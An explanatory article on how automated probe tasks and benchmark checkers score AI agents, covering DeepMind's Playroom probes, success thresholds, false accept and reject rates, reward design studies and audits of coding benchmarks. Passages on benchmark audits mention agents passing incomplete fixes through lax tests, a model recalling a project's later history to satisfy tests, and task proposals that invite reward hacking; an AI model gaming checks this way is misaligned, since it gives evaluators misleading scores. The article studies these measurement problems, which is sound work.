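# Scripted probe tasks for AI agents: writing reward functions and the risk of misleading scores

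## What a scripted probe task is

A scripted probe task, or probe, is an automated test of a single skill in an AI agent. Each probe consists of a start state, an instruction written in advance by a researcher, and a reward function, which is code that turns what the agent did into a score. The checker is the part of the reward function that decides whether the agent succeeded or failed. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group described six probes in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), a paper about agents that follow typed instructions in a simulated room. The group used probes again in papers from 2021 and 2022, and the 2022 paper also lists the probes' faults.

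### One episode of Lift

The probe called Lift tests whether an agent can find a named object and pick it up. Each episode, or run of the test, begins when the software builds a new L-shaped room whose two longest walls are between 6 and 10 metres long. The room contains two to four pieces of furniture, with two to six small objects on the floor and another two to six on top of the furniture. The software picks these objects at random from a stock of toys and household items, gives each a random colour and one of three sizes, and places the agent at a random spot, facing in a random direction. After a random delay of up to ten seconds, the agent receives a line of text, such as "Lift a ball".

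The agent sees the room as a first-person image of 96 by 72 pixels and steers a virtual robot much as a person plays a computer game. Fifteen times a second, it can turn its gaze, move, and grab or drop an object. To pass, it has to find a ball, grab it and lift it higher than 1 metre. That height is the success threshold, the value above which the checker counts the attempt as a success.

The task is scored automatically. The game engine that runs the room tracks every object's position and type, and the researchers used engine callbacks (pieces of code that run when a given event occurs) to do the scoring. The episode ends with a score of one if the agent picks up a ball, and zero if it picks up anything else or two minutes pass. The published rule doesn't specify whether a wrong object must also clear 1 metre to end the episode, or only leave the surface it was lying on.

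### The Playroom, its players and the trouble with judging them

The group called this simulated room the Playroom. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) uses a larger environment, the Playhouse, which has several adjoining rooms, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. In both environments, one player, the setter, gives an instruction or asks a question, and a second player, the solver, carries it out or answers.

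To collect training data, DeepMind paid contractors to play both setter and solver. The software showed the setter a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something". The setter looked around the room and typed their own request, and the solver had the rest of the two-minute episode to fulfil it. The Playroom data contains 610,608 episodes, roughly two years of play. Setters produced 320,144 different utterances from 24 basic prompts. In a probe task, a script replaces the setter and the agent is always the solver.

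The agents learned from these recordings mainly by behavioural cloning, which means training an agent to copy recorded human actions. At each moment *t* the agent's network assigns a probability π to every action it might take, given everything it has observed so far. Training adjusts the network so that the action the human actually took becomes more probable. For one recording, the quantity to be made small is

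L = −Σₜ ln π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ),

where aₜ is the human's action at time *t* and o₀ to oₜ are the observations up to that time. During this training the agent never acts in the room at all. It only predicts.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The DeepMind researchers did not start with this method for two reasons. First, an untrained agent hardly ever succeeds, so there is little to reinforce. They calculated that with a success rate of one in a thousand, a human judge would watch about a thousand attempts before seeing one worth rewarding. Second, they had no reward function for the Playroom as a whole and did not believe that anyone could write one.

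In one recorded episode, a setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver walked to the table, found a blue keyboard there as well, and lifted that. The researchers counted the episode as a success because the keyboard fit the words, but a checker written to detect whether the aeroplane had been lifted would have returned zero. A better checker would need a definition of "next to", and the next instruction would need a checker of its own. The Playhouse paper gives "Bring food to the table so that we can eat" as an example of an instruction the environment permits, and it is hard to say even informally how much food that is. The 2021 paper attributes the difficulty of checking success to the range of possible interactions and to standards of success that are often ambiguous or subjective.

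The first paper argues more broadly that anyone with an oracle that could evaluate every possible interaction with an agent, including how well the agent understood the person, would already have created human-level AI. This is more an analogy than a proof, and it applies to programs that people write by hand; the same paper reports attempts to train a network to do the judging. But it explains why the researchers limited the probes to what they called "very canonical interactions", for which a few statements about the physical state of the room come close to a person's judgment of success.

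### The rules of the six probes

Three of the probes require the agent to do something, and three require it to answer a question. According to the appendix to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the instruction in every probe arrives after a random delay of up to ten seconds.

| Probe | Instruction template | Success condition | Time limit | What ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | "Go near the X" | Agent moves to within 1 m of the target | 30 seconds | The time limit; the rule names no other ending |
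| Lift | "Lift an X" | Agent picks up an X higher than 1 m | 2 minutes | Picking up an X (score one), picking up anything else (zero), or the time limit (zero) |
| Position | "Put an X near a Y" | Any X is within 1 m of any Y at any time step | 2 minutes | Success, or the time limit (zero) |
| Colour | "What colour is the X" | Answer is in the set of allowed answers for that object | 2 minutes | The agent's first words, or the time limit (zero) |
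| Exist | "Is there an X in the room" | Correct yes or no | 2 minutes | The agent's first words, or the time limit (zero) |
| Count | "How many X are there in the room" | Correct number, from zero to five | 2 minutes | The agent's first words, or the time limit (zero) |

X stands for a movable object such as a ball or a teddy bear. In Go, Colour, Exist and Count, X can also be a piece of furniture, and in Go it can also be a landmark such as a door or window. Y in the Position probe is a movable object or a piece of furniture.

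Several of these rules stop an agent from scoring without doing the task. Before a Position episode starts, the software checks that no X already lies within 1 metre of a Y, because otherwise the agent would score by standing still. The generator for Exist makes yes and no the right answer about equally often, so an agent that always says yes gets about half. Count is not balanced in this way. Its most common right answers are zero, one and two, and the researchers warned that its scores mean little without those of a control agent that cannot see. Time is tightest in Go. If the clock starts with the episode, as the wording suggests, a long delay leaves the agent only about 20 of its 30 seconds.

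A single episode shows very little because the room might be easy. The researchers therefore typically ran a trained agent for 1,000 episodes of each probe, each in a fresh room, and reported the share of successes. A success rate of 50 per cent then has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), which is small compared with the differences they were looking for. On Lift, their best agent succeeded in 79 per cent of episodes, and an agent trained by plain behavioural cloning in 13 per cent. Running many episodes gives a precise success rate for the rule as written, but it doesn't show whether raising a ball above 1 metre is the right rule for "lift". People who took the same probes also scored below 100 per cent.

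The name "reward function" comes from reinforcement learning and can mislead here, because both papers state that the probe scores never served as a training reward. The best of the 2020 agents received some reinforcement learning on top of behavioural cloning, but their reward came from a second network trained to tell human behaviour from agent behaviour. An agent trained without probe scores as a reward has had no chance to learn by trial and error which failures the checker counts as successes.

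The probe scores still had some influence on the agents. For the 2020 experiments, the group trained each kind of agent twice, from different random starting values, then used the combined probe scores to pick one of the two and to decide when to stop training. This affects the agents much less than training on the scores would, but using the same probes to select an agent and then to measure it probably makes its score a little too high.

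### Why researchers wanted probes

The group already had two other ways of measuring an agent, one very cheap and one very expensive.

The log probability is the quantity L from behavioural cloning with its sign reversed, computed on recordings held out of training. It measures how well the agent predicts what a person did next. It needs no people and no new episodes, and computing it during training takes almost no extra work. But it gives every action equal weight. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), which proposed replacing much of this evaluation with a fixed set of recorded situations, points out that doing nothing counts as much in the sum as grasping an object. Players in the Playhouse data were idle for 69 per cent of the time on average, while the grasp that decides a task may occur once. The paper gives the example of a T-shaped maze, where only the choice at the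 junction matters. That choice makes up a tiny part of the total, so an agent that always turns the wrong way can still have a good log probability.

A number of this kind doesn't show whether the agent knows its colours or drops what it picks up. It can also rank agents in the wrong order. In the 2020 experiments, the agents that did best on the probes predicted recorded human actions worse than agents trained without the extra reinforcement learning. Machine learning researchers often stop training when the error on held-out data reaches its lowest point. The 2021 paper tested this with Playhouse agents of several sizes, and all of them did worse at that point than after longer training, both on the probes and according to human judges.

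The slow method is interactive evaluation, in which people give an agent live instructions and judge whether it succeeded. This comes closest to measuring what the group wanted to know, since its aim was agents that cooperate with people. According to the 2022 paper, evaluating one agent took about 2,200 five-minute episodes on average, each with about 3.5 instructions. That works out to roughly 183 hours of play and 7,700 judged instructions per agent, so comparing ten versions of a network would take over 1,800 hours.

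Besides taking money and time, human scoring was inconsistent, both between people and for the same person on different days. Without being asked to, setters also gave somewhat easier instructions to agents that seemed less able, which makes weak agents look better and narrows the gap between them and strong ones. The agent also has to run at close to normal speed because a person is waiting for it, and the largest agent in the 2022 paper was too slow to take part.

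Probes are a middle option between these two. Running six probes for 1,000 episodes each also works out to as much as 175 hours of simulated time if every episode runs to its limit, but computers can run the episodes in parallel and nobody has to be present. In the 2020 system, some machines were dedicated to fetching the latest version of the agent from the training run, testing it on the probes and logging the results, so that the researchers could follow the scores during training. Since each probe tests one skill, a low score also suggests which skill to investigate. In an early trial with a single instruction, to put a named object on the bed, the checker recorded which object ended up there. The simplest agent's scores suggested that it had learned to carry things to the bed but was choosing them at random, which an average over all actions would have hidden.

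A script also lets the researcher control the start state, which a live conversation does not. The group used this to test whether an agent could combine words it knew separately. It removed all of the roughly 23,000 episodes containing an orange duck from the training data and kept orange ducks out of the training environment. The agent still met ducks of other colours and other orange things. The researchers wrote probes such as "Lift the orange duck" and always placed a duck of another colour in the room, so that they could detect an agent that went for any duck. The agent did only slightly worse than one trained on the same number of episodes without the restriction. Interactive evaluation could hardly have answered this question, because the researchers would have had to wait for setters to ask for orange ducks in rooms that happened to contain a second duck.

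### The same three parts in current benchmarks

Most agents that laboratories test today work on computers instead of in toy-filled rooms, but their tests have the same three parts. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. The start state is a prepared machine, with files, open browser tabs, past messages and copies of services such as e-mail and banking, all in a known condition. The instruction is a user's goal, such as submitting a claim for expenses. The checker compares the machine's final state with a list of checkpoints, 27.25 per task on average, whereas Lift has a single condition. Most checkpoints are coded checks, though a language model acting as judge accounts for 11.53 per cent of the total score. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with a limit of two minutes in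 the Playroom. Coding benchmarks use software tests as the checker. *FACET* (2026) generates command-line tasks as folders, each with a file for the instruction, a directory that defines the environment and a directory of tests. Before a task counts as finished, its tests must return zero on the untouched environment and one after a reference solution has run. The first requirement serves the same purpose as the Position probe's check that no X starts out beside a Y.

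## The work of writing a reward function

The Position probe asks an agent to put one object near another. This rule is very short, but a test that works in a thousand different rooms needs much more code than the distance check, and most of the extra code prevents specific wrong scores.

### Writing "Put an X near a Y"

Writing a reward function starts with the objects. The Playroom has 23 kinds of small object and 10 kinds of furniture, but each room gets only a random handful of them. If the instruction is "Put a ball near a bed" and the room has no bed, a perfect agent scores zero. The author therefore has to name objects that are already in the room or make sure that the named objects are placed there. Randomising the objects and their positions also prevents an agent from passing by repeating one memorised route, which it could do in a room that never changed.

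Whoever writes the reward function must also list which objects each word in the instruction template can refer to. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives "ball" as an example of an X, but the stock of objects includes a basketball and a football, and nothing called just "ball". "Table" should match the dining table but not the table lamp. If the list for "ball" omits the football, an agent that correctly follows an instruction by carrying a football to the bed scores zero. This error, where the checker fails a successful attempt, is called a false reject, and passing a failed attempt is a false accept.

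The central piece of code asks the game engine for positions. If d(x, y, t) is the distance between objects x and y at time t, the score is one when

d(x, y, t) ≤ 1 m for some x of type X, some y of type Y and some t up to 2 minutes,

and zero otherwise. Each "some" is easy to get wrong. In a room with two balls, code that follows only the first ball on the engine's list would fail an agent that moved the other one. The author also has to decide which point on each object to measure from. For a mug this hardly matters, but the centre of a bed may be most of a metre from its edge.

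The same condition has to be false for every pair of objects at the start of the episode, or an idle agent would pass. A room with three balls and two tables will fail this check more often than a room with one of each, so the probe probably has fewer crowded rooms than the agent saw in training.

The random delay before the instruction keeps the agent from relying on a fixed starting moment. In the recordings the agents learned from, human setters took 26 seconds on average to give an instruction, and the time varied widely, so an instruction at the very start would have been unusual.

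The end conditions also affect the score. Success at any time step counts, so an agent that puts the ball down by the bed and then knocks it away still gets the point. Without a time limit, an agent wandering about with objects in its hand would eventually bring some X near some Y, and its score would approach 100 per cent.

Distractors are objects that give the agent a chance to be wrong. If the ball is the only thing in the room that the agent can pick up, carrying it to the bed shows little about whether the agent understood "ball". The orange-duck probes always included a duck of another colour for this reason. The ordinary Position probe relies on whatever else is in the room for distractors, and for weak agents this wasn't enough. An agent trained by behavioural cloning without any language input passed 12 per cent of Position episodes, and the same kind of agent with language passed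 14 per cent. The difference is within the margin of error, so scores at that level provide almost no evidence of whether the agent understood the instruction.

### DeepMind's complaints about cost

By 2022 the DeepMind group had worked with probes for two years, and *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* lists their drawbacks, including the significant effort needed to create them. Some code, such as the room generator and the distance function, can be reused from one probe to the next, but much of it can't. One prompt in the Playroom told human setters to ask for three or more objects in a row. A person can judge the result at a glance, but a checker needs a definition of a row, including how straight it must be and how large the gaps can be.

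The probes also needed continual refinement. In the paper's example, Lift, whoever writes the probe has to specify exactly how high counts as lifted and how much that height should depend on the object. Scores from before and after each correction are not comparable, so the researchers have to rerun their older agents or give up the comparison.

The complaint with the widest consequences is that researchers can't know which probes will track human judgement until they have written them. Suppose a probe takes c hours to write and a share p of finished probes turns out to be informative. Each informative probe then takes c/p hours on average, which is three times c if only one in three is informative. Finding out which ones are informative requires human scores for a range of agents. Researchers can reuse those scores for every later probe, but they have to run interactive evaluations first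 to learn when they can do without them.

In 2020 the group had also used an automatic score that needs no code for individual tasks. The researchers replayed a human setter's instruction in the original room and checked whether the agent first lifted the same object as the human solver had. This method covers thousands of instructions at once. But it would mark down an agent for lifting the aeroplane beside the magenta table if the human had lifted the keyboard, and it can't score instructions that involve no lifting. The researchers considered the score useful only for comparing agents and tracking their progress during training.

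### Hours per task in current benchmarks

*OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, has 300 tasks, which 30 computer science graduate students produced over two months. They spent about 2,400 person-hours on annotation and another 400 on double-checking, or about 8 hours of writing and 1.3 hours of checking per task. The writing time covers the instruction, the code that prepares the machine and the code that evaluates the result, with no separate figure for the evaluation code.

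*AgentHorizon* (2026) gives some idea of how long it takes to create a task without writing a checker. This benchmark tests AI systems that judge long computer tasks, so its annotators designed tasks and recorded themselves carrying them out. They needed 4 hours per task, and a first round of review took another 1.7 hours. The recordings total 166 hours for about 850 tasks, or roughly 12 minutes each, so most of the four hours was spent on work other than the recorded run. Part of that work was deriving a similar second task from each original. An agent that did the second task when asked for the first would have misunderstood the request, caused a bad side effect or made a critical mistake. These near misses serve the same purpose as the second duck in the Playroom.

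Subtracting 4 hours from 8 does not give the time needed to write a checker, because the two projects differ too much in their tasks and in who wrote them, and the *AgentHorizon* annotators spent some of their time recording. Still, the figures suggest that designing a good task takes a lot of time even when nobody has to write code to score it.

Human labelling can take even more work. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) evaluates the process as well as the outcome. Its annotators labelled individual steps, spending 5 to 20 hours on each task depending on the number of steps. The reviewers could identify particular faults precisely but found it hard to give comprehensive feedback on work of that length. Once written, a checker can score the next agent with almost no extra human effort, whereas labels on particular steps may not fit an agent that takes another route.

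In *OSWorld 2.0* the same annotator usually designed the task, made the input files, set up the machine and wrote the evaluation function. About 90 per cent of the final tasks came from a small group working this way. They first learned the subject from tutorials, official documentation and the software itself. This preparation is arguably part of the work of writing the checker, since somebody who doesn't know how a video editor stores a project can't write a check on the project file. The team also tried interviews with practitioners, which produced good candidates but were expensive to scale, and questionnaires, which were quick to send out but yielded few usable tasks.

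Reviewing the tasks also took a lot of work. Two more people completed each task from beginning to end. At the pace of the benchmark's skilled user, that would take about 3.2 hours for a typical task, before any corrections. There was a lot to check, because the tasks have more than 2,900 checkpoints in total, and somebody had to write each one and could have made a mistake.

### How well experts design rewards

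Research on reinforcement learning, where writing rewards is routine, suggests that expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined how researchers built rewards for self-driving cars. Researchers described their process for eight publications, and in all eight cases they had worked by trial and error, adjusting the reward's weights or components until the car drove acceptably. Of the ten papers that the study examined closely, only one fully stated its reward function, discount factor (how much later rewards count), termination conditions and time step, so readers could not have rebuilt the test in the other nine without asking the researchers for details.

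Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 experts from four US research universities at work. Seventeen were doctoral students, and all had research or practical experience in reinforcement learning or had taken an in-depth course in it. Each had one hour to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on every step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

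The participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud as they worked. The researchers paid each person 40 dollars, plus a 10-dollar bonus to those who made the ten best agents. The first 12 people struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the remaining 18 a four-by-four grid.

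People could have used the true score as the reward from the beginning, giving one for every step without hunger and zero otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from this reward, but 97 per cent of people chose something more elaborate.

To test a submitted reward, Booth and colleagues computed the behaviour that would collect the most of it and checked whether that behaviour also achieved the best possible true score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. Participants had been asked to write a reward that worked in every layout, so 53 per cent of them failed.

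One participant gave −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry only, −0.35 to being thirsty only and 1 to being neither. The agent that collects the most reward under these numbers stays at the water and drinks for ever, even though they look like a sensible ranking of how good each condition is. It gets 0.3 on most steps by staying. If it goes to the food and eats, it gets 1 a step only until thirst returns, on average after about ten steps, and then −1 a step on the way back to the water. In all, 83 per cent of participants reasoned by ranking conditions in this way, and only 30 per cent remarked on how reward adds up over time.

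Many participants had also tried a better reward than the one they submitted. The researchers ran every reward that each person had tried with three standard algorithms. They called a submission overfitted (too closely adapted to one algorithm or choice of settings) if another of that person's rewards beat it by 20,000 steps without hunger on at least one of the three. Of the 22 people to whom this test applied, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted. The threshold is low, because training lasted 5,000 episodes of 200 steps, so 20,000 steps is 2 per cent of the total, and any of a person's other rewards could beat the submission on any of the three algorithms. But some gaps were very large. With one algorithm, a reward that a participant had discarded led to 138,092 steps without hunger, while the submitted one led to 1,031.

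A computer experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on that cut-off. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards, ranked the rewards by true score, then changed one setting and ranked them again. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A reward that works well in one set-up may therefore be nearly useless in another.

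These findings apply only partly to probes, whose rewards don't train the agent. In Position, one success ends the episode, so its author needn't worry about how reward adds up. Partial credit is closer to what the participants faced, because an author who spreads points over many checkpoints has to foresee which of them an agent could collect without finishing the job. An author can also do something like overfitting by repairing a checker to suit the mistakes of the agents they watched, since the next agent may make different ones. In another respect, the participants had an easier task than the Playroom's authors, because they had an agreed true score to aim at. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that specifying such a score is often hard in itself.

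*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes checking a reward function with a measure of how far it agrees with a person's preferences about which patterns of behaviour are better. According to the paper, the measure may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person really believes, so somebody still has to look carefully at the behaviour and judge it.

### Letting a language model write the code

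Eureka, a system from 2023, used a language model to write reward functions automatically. The model drafts a reward as code, software trains an agent with it, and the results go back to the model for the next draft. Later systems search for rewards in different ways. Among the systems cited in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), RF-Agent explores a tree of candidate rewards, and REvolve improves its candidates with human feedback.

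The feedback to the model must include a measure of success separate from the reward the agent earned, because a faulty reward function may give high rewards for the wrong behaviour. This measure could be the number of steps the agent goes without hunger, or a person's opinion. In a probe, the checker is this measure, so automating rewards for training still leaves the probe's author with the main job of writing the checker.

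Wang, Ung and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPlayground*, automated the checker itself. A user types a request such as "Stack the red block on top of the yellow block", and the system turns it into a test for a simulated robot at a table. The finished task has five parts:

T = (A, ρ₀, G, ℓ, V).

A is the set of objects, ρ₀ the distribution of start states, ℓ the instruction and V a set of paraphrases. G is the success predicate, a checker that returns 1 or 0 for any state of the simulator. The researchers keep these parts separate because two programs for the same instruction can produce different scores if they differ in their tolerances, their start states or when they check for success.

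The system first fills in a fixed form with the objects, the goal and the starting arrangement, and checks for requests it can't meet, such as one for more than 26 letters. A language model then writes the program, using the simulator's documentation, a list of common errors, and two or three examples from a library of ten tasks that people wrote.

Before the system accepts the program, it checks that the code compiles and the environment starts. It searches the goal for contradictions, such as block A supporting B, B supporting C and C supporting A. It also places the objects in their goal positions, runs the simulated physics for 50 steps without any robot action, and requires G to return 1. Over another 50 steps, no object may drift more than 1 centimetre. If a test fails, a specialised repair agent changes the code and the tests begin again, for up to five rounds.

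These tests matter more than the drafting. In a trial on 26 tasks with the tests off, 96 per cent of the programs compiled, but only 12 per cent ran properly and recognised their own goal state, compared with 100 per cent when all the tests were on.

The goal-state test can catch false rejects but not false accepts, since a predicate that returned 1 for every possible arrangement of blocks would pass it. The start check in Position guards against false accepts, as does the rule in FACET that a task's tests must fail on an untouched environment. The repairs can also leave the program testing something easier than the user asked for, because they may relax a geometric condition or rewrite part of G until the goal state passes.

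Wang and colleagues had people verify the tasks by looking at rendered pictures of the start and the goal. These evaluators approved every task from the full system, but they also approved 96.2 per cent when the automatic tests were off and few of the programs worked. They could judge from the pictures whether the goal looked right, but not whether G would reject a wrong arrangement. The researchers also had a language model compare G's code with the task description. It gave the full system an average of 73.6 out of 100, although its prompt set 80 as the minimum for a match. The model may have marked too harshly, or a fair number of the predicates may have left out something the description implied. To find out, someone would have to read the code or test it on arrangements that should fail.

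RoboPlayground does save its users effort. Wang and colleagues asked 26 people to specify two block pyramids with RoboPlayground, with the AI code editor Cursor and with GenSim, an earlier task generator. The simpler pyramid took 3 minutes 53 seconds on average with RoboPlayground, 6 minutes 30 seconds with Cursor and 7 minutes 45 seconds with GenSim. On the harder pyramid, which had rules about colour and order, RoboPlayground was only about a minute faster than Cursor, a difference that could have been due to chance. Participants failed to finish 14 per cent of tasks with RoboPlayground, 32 per cent with Cursor and 56 per cent with GenSim. They had a median of four years' programming experience, though few knew much about robot simulation. Specifying a task was possible in a few minutes, compared with the 8 hours in *OS-Omni*, only because other people had already built the blocks, the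 table, the simulator's interface and the example tasks.

Desktop work isn't a closed world like that, and language models were worse at inventing tasks for *OSWorld 2.0*. Their proposals had unrealistic input files, strung unrelated operations together, and invited reward hacking because they didn't cover other valid solutions. The team used the proposals only for ideas. A coding agent wrote the first unit tests for each scoring rubric, but people then judged whether the rubric captured the intended outcome and weighted its points sensibly.

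Even in the block tasks, people set some of the numbers by hand. G accepts a letter as readable only if its face points within about 14 degrees of the expected direction and the letter is rotated by no more than about 20 degrees. Wang and colleagues tuned these limits by trial, weighing the risk of rejecting readable letters against that of accepting ambiguous ones. A user who asks for blocks that spell "ROBOT" doesn't choose the limits, but they can decide whether the robot passes when a block is turned by 15 degrees.

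## Setting the threshold for success

A checker for the instruction "Lift a ball" needs a minimum height, which the instruction doesn't give. DeepMind's group chose 1 metre, and *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* later raised the question of how much the height should depend on the object. With a 1-metre threshold, a person who raised the ball to knee height, looked at it and put it back would fail, although most people would say they had lifted it. A threshold of 10 centimetres would avoid this, but an agent that grabbed a ball and dropped it at once would probably pass too.

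The published rule also doesn't specify where the metre is measured from. About half of the small objects begin the episode on top of furniture. If the engine measures from the floor, a ball on a table 70 centimetres high has to rise only 30 centimetres instead of a full metre. If it measures from the object's starting point, an agent may have to raise a toy from a high shelf almost to the ceiling. Separate thresholds for each object would remove some of these oddities, but the author would have to choose a height for every kind of object or find a formula that covers them all.

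The Position probe applies the same one-metre threshold to a different word. Because success at any time step counts, the rule, read literally, doesn't require the agent to put anything down. An agent carrying a ball past a bed to the far wall passes as soon as the ball comes within a metre of the bed. The episode ends there, so evaluators can't see where the agent was going. This is an inference from the published wording, and the code may contain a condition that the appendix leaves out.

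The same rule can also be too strict. In a room up to 10 metres long, many people would call a ball 1.3 metres from a bed "near" it.

### What people scored

The DeepMind researchers had people take the six probes under the same conditions as the agents, without telling them whether they had passed. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives these success rates, all with standard errors below 0.03:

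| Probe | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Exist | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Count | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Go | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Lift | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Position | 0.65 | 0.37 |

People failed about one in fourteen Lift episodes but more than one in three Position episodes. The researchers concluded that success is subjective even in tasks that need little planning or dexterity, and that people's sense of when they had finished did not always match the programmed definition. Someone who leaves a ball 1.3 metres from a bed and thinks the task is done will wait until the two minutes run out.

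People also make ordinary mistakes. The 2022 paper reports human scores on the group's Standardised Test Suite (STS), in which a player continues a fixed set of recorded situations and other people judge the result. The average annotator scored roughly 73 per cent, and experts could get close to 100. The paper attributes the gap to clumsy handling of the controls, misread instructions and raters who failed others for minor faults. The STS has no coded thresholds, so people can fall well short of a perfect score without them, and some of the missing 35 points in Position are probably due to ordinary mistakes.

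Comparing the probes gives a rough idea of how many Position failures could be due to the 1-metre rule. A Position episode is roughly a Lift followed by a Go with the object in hand. If the two parts failed independently, at the rates people showed in those probes, about 78 per cent of Position episodes would succeed (0.93 × 0.84). People succeeded in 65 per cent, even though Position allows two minutes and Go only 30 seconds. The 1-metre rule could explain the 13-point gap, but so could having to find two objects instead of one. To find out, somebody would have to show other people recordings of the failed episodes and ask them whether the ball was near the bed.

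### Two kinds of error in one score

A checker's false accept rate, *a*, is the share of failed attempts that it passes. Its false reject rate, *r*, is the share of successful attempts that it fails. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share *s* of its episodes. The checker passes a share 1 − r of those, and a share *a* of the other 1 − s, so

observed score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a.

Suppose people truly succeeded in 95 per cent of Position episodes and the checker never passed a failure. Then 0.65 = 0.95(1 − *r*), so *r* is about 0.32, meaning the checker rejected almost a third of the good placements. If people succeeded only 80 per cent of the time, *r* drops to 0.19. The human score alone can't separate the checker's errors from the people's, but it does limit how large they can be. On Lift, with *a* again at zero, *r* is at most 0.07 for people, so the 1-metre threshold lowered their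 score only slightly.

The correction can be large. The best agent scored 0.37 on Position. If the checker rejected its good placements at the same rate of 0.32, its true success rate was about 0.54.

When *a* and *r* are the same for every agent and add up to less than one, the errors shrink the differences between agents' scores but don't change the agents' order. The formula can be rewritten as *a* + *s*(1 − *r* − *a*), so with *r* = 0.32 and *a* = 0, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6.8.

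The order can change when the rates differ from one agent to another. In an invented example, both agents have a = 0.05. Agent A truly succeeds in 80 per cent of episodes but often leaves the object slightly more than a metre away, which gives it an *r* of 0.30. Agent B succeeds in only 70 per cent but places things closer, so its *r* is 0.10. Their observed scores are

A: 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.57

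B: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.645.

The worse agent leads by 7.5 points, and running more episodes would only measure the wrong order more precisely.

The relative importance of the two errors also changes as agents improve. Suppose a weak agent succeeds 5 per cent of the time and is scored with the same error rates as agent A. Its observed score is 0.0825, and more than half of its passes are actually failures. The checker therefore overrates this agent, even though it underrates agent A. Lenient thresholds distort scores most when agents are weak, and strict ones when agents are strong, so a threshold that worked at the start of a project may need changing by the end.

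### Tests that reject working code

Software tests usually have no distance threshold to set, but whoever writes them still has to decide which solutions to accept. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, but not the tests, and its solution has to pass all of them. OpenAI put the set together in 2024 to get rid of faulty tests. Three engineers independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidates.

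By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any they flagged. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of the problems. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5 per cent of the problems and checked for functions missing from the description in 18.8 per cent. Another 5.1 per cent had other faults.

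The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the full set. Any faulty tests among the other 362 problems would add to that number.

One of the faulty problems comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make the tool's diagrams show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function, but the task description doesn't mention its name, so a working solution that calls it something else fails with an import error.

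Tests like this favor models that have seen a project's later history in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that the software had added it in about version 4.1. A model that has seen this later history has a lower *r* than an equally skilled model that hasn't, so under the formula a less skilled model can score higher than a more skilled one.

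OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that benchmark too. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 of them. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the 731). In the other, five engineers examined each task and identified 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true number may be higher.

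Some of these faults make a task easier. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. In the agent review, the figure was 4.1 per cent, the largest difference between the two reviews. The best pass rate on the benchmark had already reached 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory.

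### Checkers against expert judgement

Audits of tests show that errors are possible, but measuring *a* and *r* requires people to judge whole runs, including the ones that passed. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents, which work through a browser. The runs covered five benchmarks and agents built on four language models. A second annotator also labelled some of the runs, and the two annotators agreed about success on 89.3 per cent of them.

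The benchmarks' own rule-based checkers were much worse at recognising success than failure. When a checker passed a run, the experts agreed in 83.8 per cent of cases. But the checkers passed only 55.9 per cent of the runs that the experts considered successful, so *r* was about 0.44. In one example, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The checker rejects a full sentence that correctly names Acadia National Park because it accepts only the name by itself.

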